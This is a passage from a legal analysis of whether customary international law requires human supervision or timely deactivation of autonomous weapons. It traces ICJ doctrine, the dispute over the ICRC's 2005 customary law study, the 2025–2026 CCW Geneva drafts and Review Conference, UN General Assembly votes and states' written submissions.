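A written rule can correspond to custom in three ways. It may *codify* a customary rule that already exists. It may *crystallise* an emerging one, as states come to follow its wording in practice and accept it as law. Or it may lead states to develop a new practice that they accept as law.

Equidistance failed on all three counts. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the 1958 convention had crystallised a rule, not that it had codified an existing one. But the International Court of Justice noted that the International Law Commission, the article's drafter, had proposed the method with considerable hesitation and "somewhat on an experimental basis". States could also opt out of the article by making a reservation when they joined, which would be odd if it expressed a rule that already bound everyone.

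In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf had become customary law after its adoption. The Court accepted that a treaty provision can become custom in this way but would not assume it lightly. The provision must be capable of forming the basis of a general rule, and the Court doubted that Article 6 was, because it put agreement between the parties first and had an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning was unsettled. A state could raise a similar objection to a duty to deactivate a weapon "where appropriate". But vague wording does not always prevent a rule from becoming customary. For example, the duty to take feasible precautions is customary despite disputes over what "feasible" means.

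Draft treaties and consensus reports can play the same roles as resolutions. The International Law Commission looks at the wording, the negotiations, the degree of support and what delegations say when they adopt the text. Adoption by consensus means only that nobody blocked the text. Türkiye, for example, said it could join the 2026 consensus in Geneva without accepting the formulations as settled custom. A text does not reflect, crystallise or start a rule if it proposes something new, its drafters leave its legal status open and states do not act on it afterwards. But even a non-binding text can help to create custom if states later begin to follow it and say that the law requires them to.

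Calls for a treaty are also ambiguous. States may want one because they believe the law has a gap, or because they want to make an existing duty clearer and easier to enforce, so their explanations matter more than the calls themselves.

### Objectors and regional rules

A state is exempt from a customary rule as a "persistent objector" only if it objects clearly while the rule is forming, makes its objection known to other states and maintains it consistently. It need not protest on every occasion, but it must repeat the objection when silence would suggest that it had dropped it. If it does drop the objection, it becomes bound by the rule. According to the International Law Commission, a state claiming this exemption must prove that it qualifies.

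Persistent objection exempts only the state that objects, and it applies only if a rule has formed despite the objection. If a significant number of states object, there may be no general acceptance, in which case no rule has formed and no state needs an exemption.

Custom can also bind a limited group of states, often in one region, and the Commission calls this "particular" customary law. It is harder to prove in one respect, because all the states in the group must have accepted the practice as law among themselves. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom let a state sheltering someone in its embassy decide for itself whether the person's offence was political. The International Court of Justice found the region's practice too contradictory, and too influenced by political expediency, to recognise that rule.

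In principle, states with a common cause could develop a customary rule on autonomous weapons among themselves, even if they are not from the same region. But the rule would bind only the states that had accepted it, and these are unlikely to be the ones its supporters worry about most.

### The dispute over the ICRC's 2005 study

These questions of method are particularly difficult in the law of war, where much of the relevant conduct takes place in secret or under fire. In 1995, an international Red Cross conference asked the ICRC to report on the customary rules of IHL, and the ICRC presented its study in March 2005. MacLaren and Schwendimann write in *An Exercise in the Development of International Law* that the study aimed to take a "photograph" of the existing rules. It identified 161 rules and found that 149 of them also apply in civil wars. Crimes of War noted that governments had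 not endorsed the study and cautioned against treating it as a definitive codification.

The United States sent the ICRC its first reaction to the study in November 2006, in a letter signed by Bellinger and Haynes, the chief lawyers of the State and Defense Departments. A journal published the letter as *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007). The lawyers did not reject every rule, but they thought the study relied too heavily on military manuals, General Assembly resolutions and statements by the ICRC and other organisations. They wanted more evidence of what armed forces did in operations, including conduct that contradicted the proposed rules.

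The two American lawyers also accused the study of merging the two elements, practice and legal conviction. The study had called separating them "very difficult and largely theoretical" and said that sufficiently dense practice generally contained the conviction. The lawyers replied that a manual may simply repeat a country's treaty obligations or set out policy. The United States, for example, applies the rules in its manuals to every kind of armed conflict but does not consider itself legally bound to do so in civil wars.

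The two sides also disagreed about which states count as specially affected. Under the study's approach, any country that had taken part in a conflict could qualify if its conduct there was relevant to the rule. Bellinger and Haynes reserved the term for states with a "distinctive history of participation" in war. Their definition favours countries that fight often, but they also quoted the jurist Theodor Meron, who included both major military powers and occupied states, which may have plenty of experience of war without being powerful.

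The Commission's 2018 conclusions support the American position that each element needs separate proof and that the ICRC's own statements are not practice. They are closer to the study in that they count verbal acts as practice and do not rank battlefield conduct above other forms. One practical reason not to insist on operational evidence alone is that, as a UN war crimes tribunal noted in the *Tadić* case, what states do on the battlefield is difficult to observe. But with autonomous weapons, a manual's instruction to supervise a system does not show whether crews do so in combat or whether their government thinks the law requires it.

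Bellinger and Haynes also thought the study often stated rules too broadly. One of its rules requires parties to a conflict to respect and protect humanitarian relief workers. They objected that this rule left out limits found in treaties, such as the need for the host state's consent. A proposed rule can therefore fail because its wording goes further than the evidence, even if some narrower duty exists.

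### Questions for a rule on supervision or deactivation

Anyone who claims that custom already requires supervision or timely deactivation has to answer these questions:

1. What must states do, and with which weapons? Evidence that armed forces fit timers to munitions does not prove that a person must watch them.
2. Is this a separate rule, or an application of the duty to take feasible precautions?
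3. Do the states that build, use and face these weapons follow the rule in comparable situations, and do other governments know about it?
4. Do they follow it because they believe the law requires it, or for reasons of safety, policy or military efficiency?
5. When a state uses a weapon that nobody can supervise or stop, do others call it a breach, and how does that state defend itself?
6. If the evidence is a resolution or consensus text, did its supporters mean to state existing law, and who disagreed?
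7. If a rule has formed, did any state object early, clearly and consistently enough to be exempt?

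## What states agreed and refused to agree in the Geneva talks

CCW delegations have argued about the human role in autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and their drafts and statements are the fullest official record of governments' views on that role. By September 2026, they had agreed that complying with the law of war requires some form of human control, but not that a person must supervise every autonomous weapon. In November, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

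### The principles of 2019 and the report of 2023

According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these, people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use complies with international law, but it may take different forms and happen at different stages of a weapon's life. A government could therefore count an engineer's work on the target profile as human involvement, even if nobody watched the weapon after launch. None of the principles mentions deactivation, which the ICRC already treated as a minimum requirement in 2019.

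The expert group's 2023 report was more specific. The group concluded that upholding the law of war requires control over these weapons. It also recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train operators properly. Commanders can do all of this before launch. The list again omitted deactivation, so the report supports limits set in advance more than it supports a means of deactivating the weapon.

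### The deactivation clause of December 2025

In 2024 the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so a reference to "paragraph 7" is ambiguous without the version's date.

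Under part III, paragraph 7(D) of the version of 18 December 2025, headed GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The "and/or" would let a state comply by giving the user a command that stops the weapon, by building in an automatic mechanism, or by doing both. A radar-hunting munition with no radio receiver would satisfy the clause if its battery died permanently after 30 minutes. The December draft left the choice to the state, whereas the ICRC would accept an automatic mechanism as a substitute only where a person could not feasibly supervise and stop the weapon.

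The word "supervision" does not appear in the December draft, though several of its measures come close to it. Under paragraph 7(A), states should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of command and have a human assess the legal obligations. Under 7(C), the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. Part IV contains a measure against automation bias, and part V recommends human-machine interfaces that people can understand, but the draft does not specify when anyone must watch them. An army could therefore follow all these recommendations and still launch a munition that nobody monitors in flight.

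The general requirement in paragraph 6 was for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term "context-appropriate" would let a missile-defence crew work differently from the users of a munition that searches a valley for half an hour. It would also let a state accept the requirement and then argue that its own context called for very little control after launch.

### "Should", "must" and "shall"

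The December draft used different verbs for different kinds of commitment. Attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon "is prohibited", and human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. But states only "should" ensure that judgement and control through the listed measures, which included timely deactivation.

"Should" normally indicates a recommendation, but the drafting here is less clear. Part IV opens with a list of things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", which puts the list outside existing law. Paragraph 7 lacks that phrase, so a reader could take its measures either as good practice or as the way to fulfil an existing duty. Paragraph 8 adds that states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use these weapons. A procurement office that considered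 an abort function but rejected it as too expensive could claim to have met this requirement.

A paragraph's position in the draft may also indicate its legal status. Part II of the December draft restates existing law, for instance that IHL binds people and not machines. The Chair had moved human judgement and control out of the part on existing law and into part III, alongside the specific measures, which might mean that some delegations did not regard it as settled law. I would not put much weight on the move, because part III also contains the ban on attacking civilians, which no delegation thinks is new, and because the Chair's next version, dated 5 June 2026, no longer had the boxes that separated the parts.

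According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) meeting of 3 September, the Chair said he had removed one paragraph because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which "implies treaty language", and replacing it with "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He suggested that the matter might come back in future negotiations on an instrument.

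That paragraph, number 34 in the preceding version, concerned manufacturing and related issues. Its counterpart in the December draft was an instruction to states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair's remark therefore does not prove that delegations rejected a duty to supervise or deactivate, but it does show why the choice of verb was so hard. "Should" understates a duty that already exists, and "shall" looks like an attempt to create one that doesn't, so delegations that disagree about the existing law cannot easily agree on either word.

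### The disputes of the final week

On 7 July 2026 the Chair circulated the first draft of the group's final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1. Paragraph 36 of that draft required human judgement and control and set out four measures, (a) to (d), for achieving it. In its August working paper, the ICRC warned that the level of detail in those measures "must not be lost". It also wanted to keep paragraph 32, which banned the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and paragraph 39(c), on making the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Paragraphs 32 and 39(c) were both contested when the group met on 31 August.

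The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported the debate in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). On 2 September, Israel proposed that the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects refer only to limiting effects, not to anticipating them. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but that states can lawfully use a weapon without foreseeing its effects, since surprises are common in war. The United States objected that the paragraph duplicated another one, under which states may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the wording had long been in the draft without anyone questioning it and that it fully reflected existing obligations.

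The law judges attackers on the information they had, as Israel rightly said. But the paragraph banned only the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", so it called for no more foresight than existing law. That supports Austria's reading, and perhaps also the American complaint that the paragraph added little.

Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for systems that people could predict. The argument was partly about supervision, because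 someone who does not know how a weapon normally behaves will struggle to notice when it is going wrong.

Delegations also disagreed over word order. The June draft had "human judgement and control", but some delegations preferred "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only the judgement. According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan were among those who resisted the change because "control" by itself could include control by a machine with no person involved.

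At the September 2025 session, Pakistan had explained what it meant by "human judgement" and "human control". Human judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Human control is the ability to act on the answers, including the authority to start an attack, the ability to stop one that is under way, and real power to change its method or target. Under that definition, a person who cannot stop the weapon does not fully control it. Other delegations that accepted the word "control" did not have to accept Pakistan's definition.

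### The last hours before adoption

On 3 September, the Chair presented a revised draft, which renumbered the paragraphs again. Most of the delegations that spoke that morning were ready or nearly ready to accept it. South Korea's delegate said "we are actually there", and Canada and France could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. Belgium, Brazil and Austria regretted losing the paragraph on manufacture but did not insist on restoring it. Russia said that some points still needed work, including new language it had not had time to study. The United States thought the text was robust enough to move the discussion forward but wanted to check how it stated the law.

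By the next day, agreement looked less likely, and the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described doubts about whether the group would agree on anything. The Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date. The official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

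The Washington Post reported three weeks later that American and Russian diplomats had forced safeguards out of the text. Its sources were documents and three people familiar with the negotiations, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports that the two delegations revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and deleted wording about operating the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The deletions also included a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

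A duty to review each target before an attack would have been closer to authorisation than to supervision. Governments that want autonomous weapons had an obvious reason to oppose it, and its omission does not mean the group rejected every weaker form of control.

### What the adopted report kept

The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, still requires human involvement in general terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts this among the report's positive elements, along with the characterisation in paragraph 25 and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, when the Chair presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee a week later, he listed a requirement of control and human judgement (the reversed word order had prevailed) to ensure compliance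 with the "international law applicable in armed conflict". He added that the report specifies how people exercise that control and sets out relevant measures.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrows the legal scope from international law as a whole to IHL. The references to design matter most for deactivation, because an army can decide on the day of an attack how long to let a munition search but cannot add a radio receiver that the manufacturer left out. Paragraph 8 of the December draft expressly mentioned design, so the agreed text gives less support than that draft to the argument that states must design weapons so that people can stop them.

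한겨레21 compared the adopted report with the June draft and found that the final text also omitted the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, a limit on the number of engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously, and the paragraph on reviewing later changes to a weapon's targeting functions. The magazine also lists as omitted a clause that would have stopped a weapon from materially changing its targets or mission parameters without a person's action or approval. Türkiye's delegate was still referring to mission parameters in paragraph 36(d) a few hours before adoption, so delegations presumably cut or rewrote that clause during the evening.

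The July draft seems to have kept the clause on timely deactivation, though this is harder to establish. The December draft had five measures in paragraph 7, while the July draft had four in paragraph 36. In August the ICRC complained that a restriction to objects that are military by nature, which it traced to paragraph 7(E) of the December draft, had disappeared. That would account for the missing measure.

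Neither Human Rights Watch nor 한겨레21 lists deactivation among the September deletions. The magazine reported the loss of a cap on the number of engagements, so it would probably have reported the loss of a deactivation clause too. The clause may well have survived in some form, but two critics not mentioning its removal is weak evidence, and it doesn't tell us the wording. Citing the adopted report for a duty of timely deactivation therefore requires quoting the clause and checking whether it still contains "should" and "and/or". If it does, the group agreed to recommend that states either make these weapons stoppable or have them stop by themselves. That would be a useful commitment, but much less than the ICRC asked for.

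The report also limits its own effect through its first recommendation, which is that the Review Conference should consider and endorse the set of elements "without prejudging its nature" and without prejudice to later discussions. According to the United Nations transcript of the March session, the Chair considered putting the elements either in an annex, as states had done with the 2019 principles, or directly in the report's conclusions. The group chose the conclusions, which may make the elements slightly more prominent but does not make them binding.

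### What delegations said they were agreeing to

In the final week, several governments explained what they thought the text was. These explanations come from automatic, unofficial transcripts that garble some names and phrases, so their general sense is more reliable than any single word.

Portugal was the bluntest, with its delegate saying on 3 September that "we are not negotiating a treaty" and that the group was "not codifying or developing new international law". France also reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty. Both countries were urging others to accept the draft, not trying to weaken it. Portugal argued that the absence of legal consequences gave everyone more flexibility. This argument may have helped to win consensus, but it makes the result harder to present later as a statement of binding law.

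Other delegations treated at least parts of the text as existing law. Austria said the paragraph on unforeseeable effects was existing law. Switzerland wanted to know whether the draft preserved existing obligations under IHL "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". The United States took a similar but more sceptical approach. Its delegate wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear which parts were not legal principles. He noted that states are parties to different treaties and hold different views of the law.

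Türkiye made the most detailed statement, shortly before adoption on 4 September, in which it declined to acknowledge the formulations as settled customary law. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, including for self-protection and navigation. It regarded the whole text as a "technical reference" and opposed using it as the basis for a binding instrument.

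Türkiye's objection to constant direct control does not rule out supervision, because a supervisor does not control a weapon directly and might be needed only in some phases. But under Türkiye's reading, a commander could authorise the parameters, launch the weapon and do nothing more, as long as the attack complied with the rest of the law.

The delegate also said that "must" in paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 was meant to reflect existing obligations. Paragraph 36, which contained measures on the human role, was not on the list, though Türkiye said that its list was not complete. The omission is consistent with the December draft, which put those measures under "should".

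Russia set out its position at the preparatory committee, after the group adopted the report. It called human control "an important element" in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states themselves should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans, and thought that autonomous weapons could bring advantages under IHL. On this view, one state could exercise human control through a supervisor with an abort button, and another through a target profile and a timer.

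China said much less. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" on emerging technologies, and hoped that the Review Conference would reach a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. This does not show whether China thinks the law already requires supervision or deactivation. The remarks of India and Israel on the meaning of "explainability" do not show their views on that question either, because both were objecting to particular words, and a government can do that while keeping its own weapons under close supervision.

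Austria told the preparatory committee that humans "must always remain in control" and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It directly disagreed with Russia about who decides what control means, even though both countries had just accepted the same report.

### How many states wanted a treaty

By September 2026, a majority of CCW parties wanted negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 percent). Halfway through the Review Conference in November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots gave a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

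The two totals and the count of 42 states that Brazil spoke for in 2025 measure slightly different things. Brazil's group said it was ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the Chair's rolling text, while the 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A country can want a treaty without wanting to negotiate it in a body that requires consensus, and some of the states in these totals, including six of the 76, are not parties to the convention and have no say in its decisions. The rise from 42 to 98 in 14 months therefore probably overstates how quickly governments changed their minds, though support was clearly growing.

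These totals do not measure how many states wanted compulsory supervision. A government may support negotiations because it expects to secure a strong rule on human control, or in the hope of preventing one by taking part.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed public account of its final days. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on corridor talk, but traces the changes in wording closely.

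Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference, on the Monday. It had used procedure in this way before. On 31 August it had agreed to the expert group's rules of procedure on condition that campaigners and other outside bodies did not accuse states of anything. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the decision would be "null and void" if they did.

The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week, and about a dozen states supported a more ambitious deadline of one year. By Thursday evening, the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

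Delegations also disagreed about how far the new document should restate existing law or add to it. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday a new version proposed a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" IHL, set out measures to strengthen its implementation, and develop further rules "where appropriate". The word "codify" could have suited both governments that think the law already requires human control and want it in writing, and governments that want to keep new obligations out. The final mandate, as Løvold describes it, has "no clear content", so the conference left the matter open.

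Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step during the night:

1. The "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol".
2. It turned into an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then lost the presumption.
3. At around 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
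4. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold, the head of its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The United States had also worked on the text, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both countries. But the last concessions Løvold describes were made to satisfy Russia, so the two countries may have objected to different things.

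The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler (2026) noted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The expert group will continue the work until 2028 and is to recommend whether the resulting document should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The site dates the decision to 20 November, the official last day, although delegates were still bargaining on the morning of the 21st.

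The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one. In 2023, states asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", and they have now asked for the instrument itself. It could in principle become a binding protocol with a clause on supervision or deactivation, but a single state could block that at a later meeting, and the group will start from a text that has already lost much of its detail. Løvold concluded that states serious about limiting these weapons would have to look outside the CCW.

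## What states have declared outside the Geneva talks

At the CCW, any party can block a text. In other forums, governments can outvote an opponent, sign a declaration without it, or put their own view in writing, so their statements are often bolder, though not always better evidence of custom. A government may claim that the law already requires supervision or deactivation, ask states to create such a duty, promise to follow it as policy, or reject it. Only a claim that the duty already exists directly supports acceptance as law. Even that claim may concern "human control" in general, which some states understand as limits set before launch, with nobody watching the weapon afterwards.

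### Four years of votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. Austria introduced the first resolution with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee and that eight states abstained, including China, Israel and Türkiye.

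The 2024 resolution mandated talks in New York in 2025 that would include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists 15 abstentions, including China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, as well as Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the other four border it, so they may not have wanted to encourage limits on weapons they expect to need.

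In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States opposed that year's resolutions on military AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained in the 2023 committee vote or the 2024 vote of the full Assembly. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

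| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The full Assembly's 2023 figures come from *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone Toward New International Law* (2024), published by SGI, a Buddhist organisation. The later figures come from UN records of the two resolutions, both called *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024; United Nations, 2025).

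The states in these large, steady majorities were mostly voting about process. In 2023 they stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", but did not specify what that role should be. A state that asks for talks in New York or progress in Geneva does not commit itself to supervising a weapon. Canada supported the 2023 resolution, yet told the Secretary-General a few months later that it was "unclear at this stage" what gaps in the law a new instrument would fill.

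A vote against or an abstention is just as hard to interpret. China abstained in the 2023 and 2024 committee votes. In its written submission to the Secretary-General, it expressed fear that moving the discussion to other forums would undo what states had achieved at the CCW, which suggests a reason for abstaining unrelated to supervision.

The Assembly was much more direct about human oversight in a separate 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons. The text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" that "human control and oversight" continue over the systems that command and control these weapons, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that every nuclear-armed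 state voted against it or abstained.

Even a "demand" from the General Assembly does not bind its members, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to infer a customary ban on nuclear weapons from Assembly resolutions that many states had opposed. The nuclear resolution containing the "demand" got 46 fewer votes than Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons from the same session, so Austria might well have lost part of its majority if it had included a similar demand.

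### What governments told the Secretary-General

Following the 2023 resolution, the Secretary-General invited every state to send its views and published the replies with a summary in July 2024 as report A/79/88, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024). These replies are more detailed than a vote on someone else's draft, and they reveal more about governments' legal views because governments wrote them themselves.

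The summary mentions deactivation several times and gives it a different status each time. The ability to "interrupt or deactivate the system" is listed as a necessary element of human control. Self-destruct and self-deactivation features are among the safeguards that states "should" put in place to ensure compliance with IHL. The suggested ways to reduce risk include "continuous operator monitoring" of the weapons, "ensuring the possibility of termination". This last item is close to the ICRC's demand for both supervision and deactivation, but the summary does not identify who suggested it. To find out what a particular government thinks the law requires, one has to read its own submission.

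### Claims that the duty already exists

Few governments say that existing law requires supervision or deactivation. More say that it requires some kind of human control. Canada, for example, wrote that weapons operating "without a degree of human control and accountability" would not comply with IHL. But it also said that states should next seek a common understanding of what human involvement compliance requires. If Canada thinks states have not yet agreed on that, it is unlikely to be claiming that customary law already requires a human supervisor.

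Guatemala said more bluntly that creating a lethal system that is "not controlled by a human being" violates the right to life and IHL, because a court cannot hold a weapon criminally responsible. This is a clear claim about existing law, but the reason given does not support a requirement for supervision, because a court could convict the officer who launched a munition into a crowded valley even if nobody watched it afterwards.

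Germany considers lethal autonomous weapons incompatible with international law, but it defines them narrowly, as systems that act outside human control and a responsible chain of command, allow no further human intervention, and can set their own objectives or change their mission without human validation. A radar-hunting munition with a fixed target profile and a 30-minute battery cannot set its own objectives, so it would fall outside the definition even if nobody could recall it. Germany lists self-destruction and self-deactivation as technical safeguards for the weapons with autonomous functions that it would permit. It adds that people have to be "continuously able to exercise control", which is closer to supervision, but it presents this as good design and does not cite a legal rule.

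France came close to naming supervision when it wrote that humans must keep the capacity to "monitor the reliability and usability of the systems" during deployment and to approve any substantial change to the mission. However, it introduced its list with "to the extent required by international humanitarian law", which leaves open how much monitoring the law requires. Monitoring reliability is also a narrower task than supervising an attack, because a munition can work perfectly while refugees enter the target area.

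The strongest statements came from Egypt and Costa Rica. Egypt wrote that autonomous weapons "must remain under meaningful human control and supervision" to ensure responsibility and accountability under international law. It called delegating the decision to kill to a machine "a grave violation of international humanitarian law". Costa Rica wrote that autonomous weapons "cannot comply with the principles of international law" unless people can still exercise judgement and intervene when force is used. It said human control requires, among other things, the ability to "deactivate the system when necessary".

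Costa Rica has said that the law requires human control and that control requires an off switch. Together, these statements support an argument that a duty of deactivation already exists, but Costa Rica did not draw that conclusion itself, and it said that the current framework "does not have all the answers". Egypt's "must" could express a legal duty, but in the same submission Egypt also asks for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons and says the necessary rules still need to be developed. Neither government says that customary law requires people to supervise these weapons or be able to deactivate them.

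These two submissions still have some value as evidence. Costa Rica calls itself an "unarmed democracy", so it has no practice of supervising such weapons to match its words, but its legal opinion counts. For a general rule to exist, many more governments would have to say the same thing, and more clearly.

### Calls to create the duty

By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons since its monitoring began. Fiji had put the number at 109 in May 2024. The count of 130 is higher than the 98 that campaigners reported at the November Review Conference, presumably because it is a running total of statements made in any forum.

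The proposal closest to the ICRC's wording is a draft "protocol VI" to the CCW, which 13 delegations first submitted in 2022. Chile, Colombia, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and ten other states described it in a joint submission to the Secretary-General. The protocol would contain measures to ensure "effective human oversight, intervention and deactivation of autonomous weapons systems". The sponsors, who include Guatemala and Costa Rica, argued that new binding rules are necessary because current IHL "does not hold all the answers".

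The joint submission mentions deactivation as part of a proposal for new rules, so it is good evidence of what these states want but much weaker evidence of what they think already binds them. Asking for a treaty does not contradict their claims about existing law.

Regional declarations are more general. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in La Ribera de Belén, Costa Rica, adopted the Belén Communiqué. More than 30 countries endorsed it, according to Human Rights Watch. The states called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" and saw "an urgent need for new prohibitions and regulations". They did not mention supervision or deactivation. In April 2024, West African states meeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, similarly called for a binding instrument.

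A month after Belén, the leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries repeated much of the communiqué at a summit in Santo Domingo. This brought in Spain, Portugal and Andorra, so the position was no longer purely regional. Nicaragua was one of the 22 but abstained on the General Assembly resolution the following year.

The word "new" in these communiqués is evidence against reading them as statements of existing law, though a government may use the word loosely. Some submissions are clearer. Fiji wrote that existing IHL "is inadequate to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapons". Austria considers existing law fully applicable to these weapons but "not sufficiently developed" to meet all the challenges.

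A state can also want a treaty on human control without asking for a supervisor. Austria, one of the most active supporters of a treaty, told the Secretary-General that people can achieve meaningful control by understanding the weapon, assessing the context of its use, and limiting its targets, its area, the length of the mission and the number of engagements. An officer could do all of this before launch, and Austria's statement did not mention a means of stopping the weapon.

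China wants a ban too, but only on weapons it regards as "unacceptable", and suggests the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. It had earlier proposed five characteristics of such weapons to the expert group, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. Major military powers rarely refer to deactivation in this way. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, China could field one that nobody can switch off, as long as it lacks one of the other four. China also wrote that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing IHL is adequate for these weapons, which makes it hard to cite China as believing that a specific duty already exists.

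### Promises made as policy

The most explicit promise about deactivation is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. Its endorsers agree that states should have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to respond "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. In *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, Vergun reported an early State Department count of 47 endorsing states.

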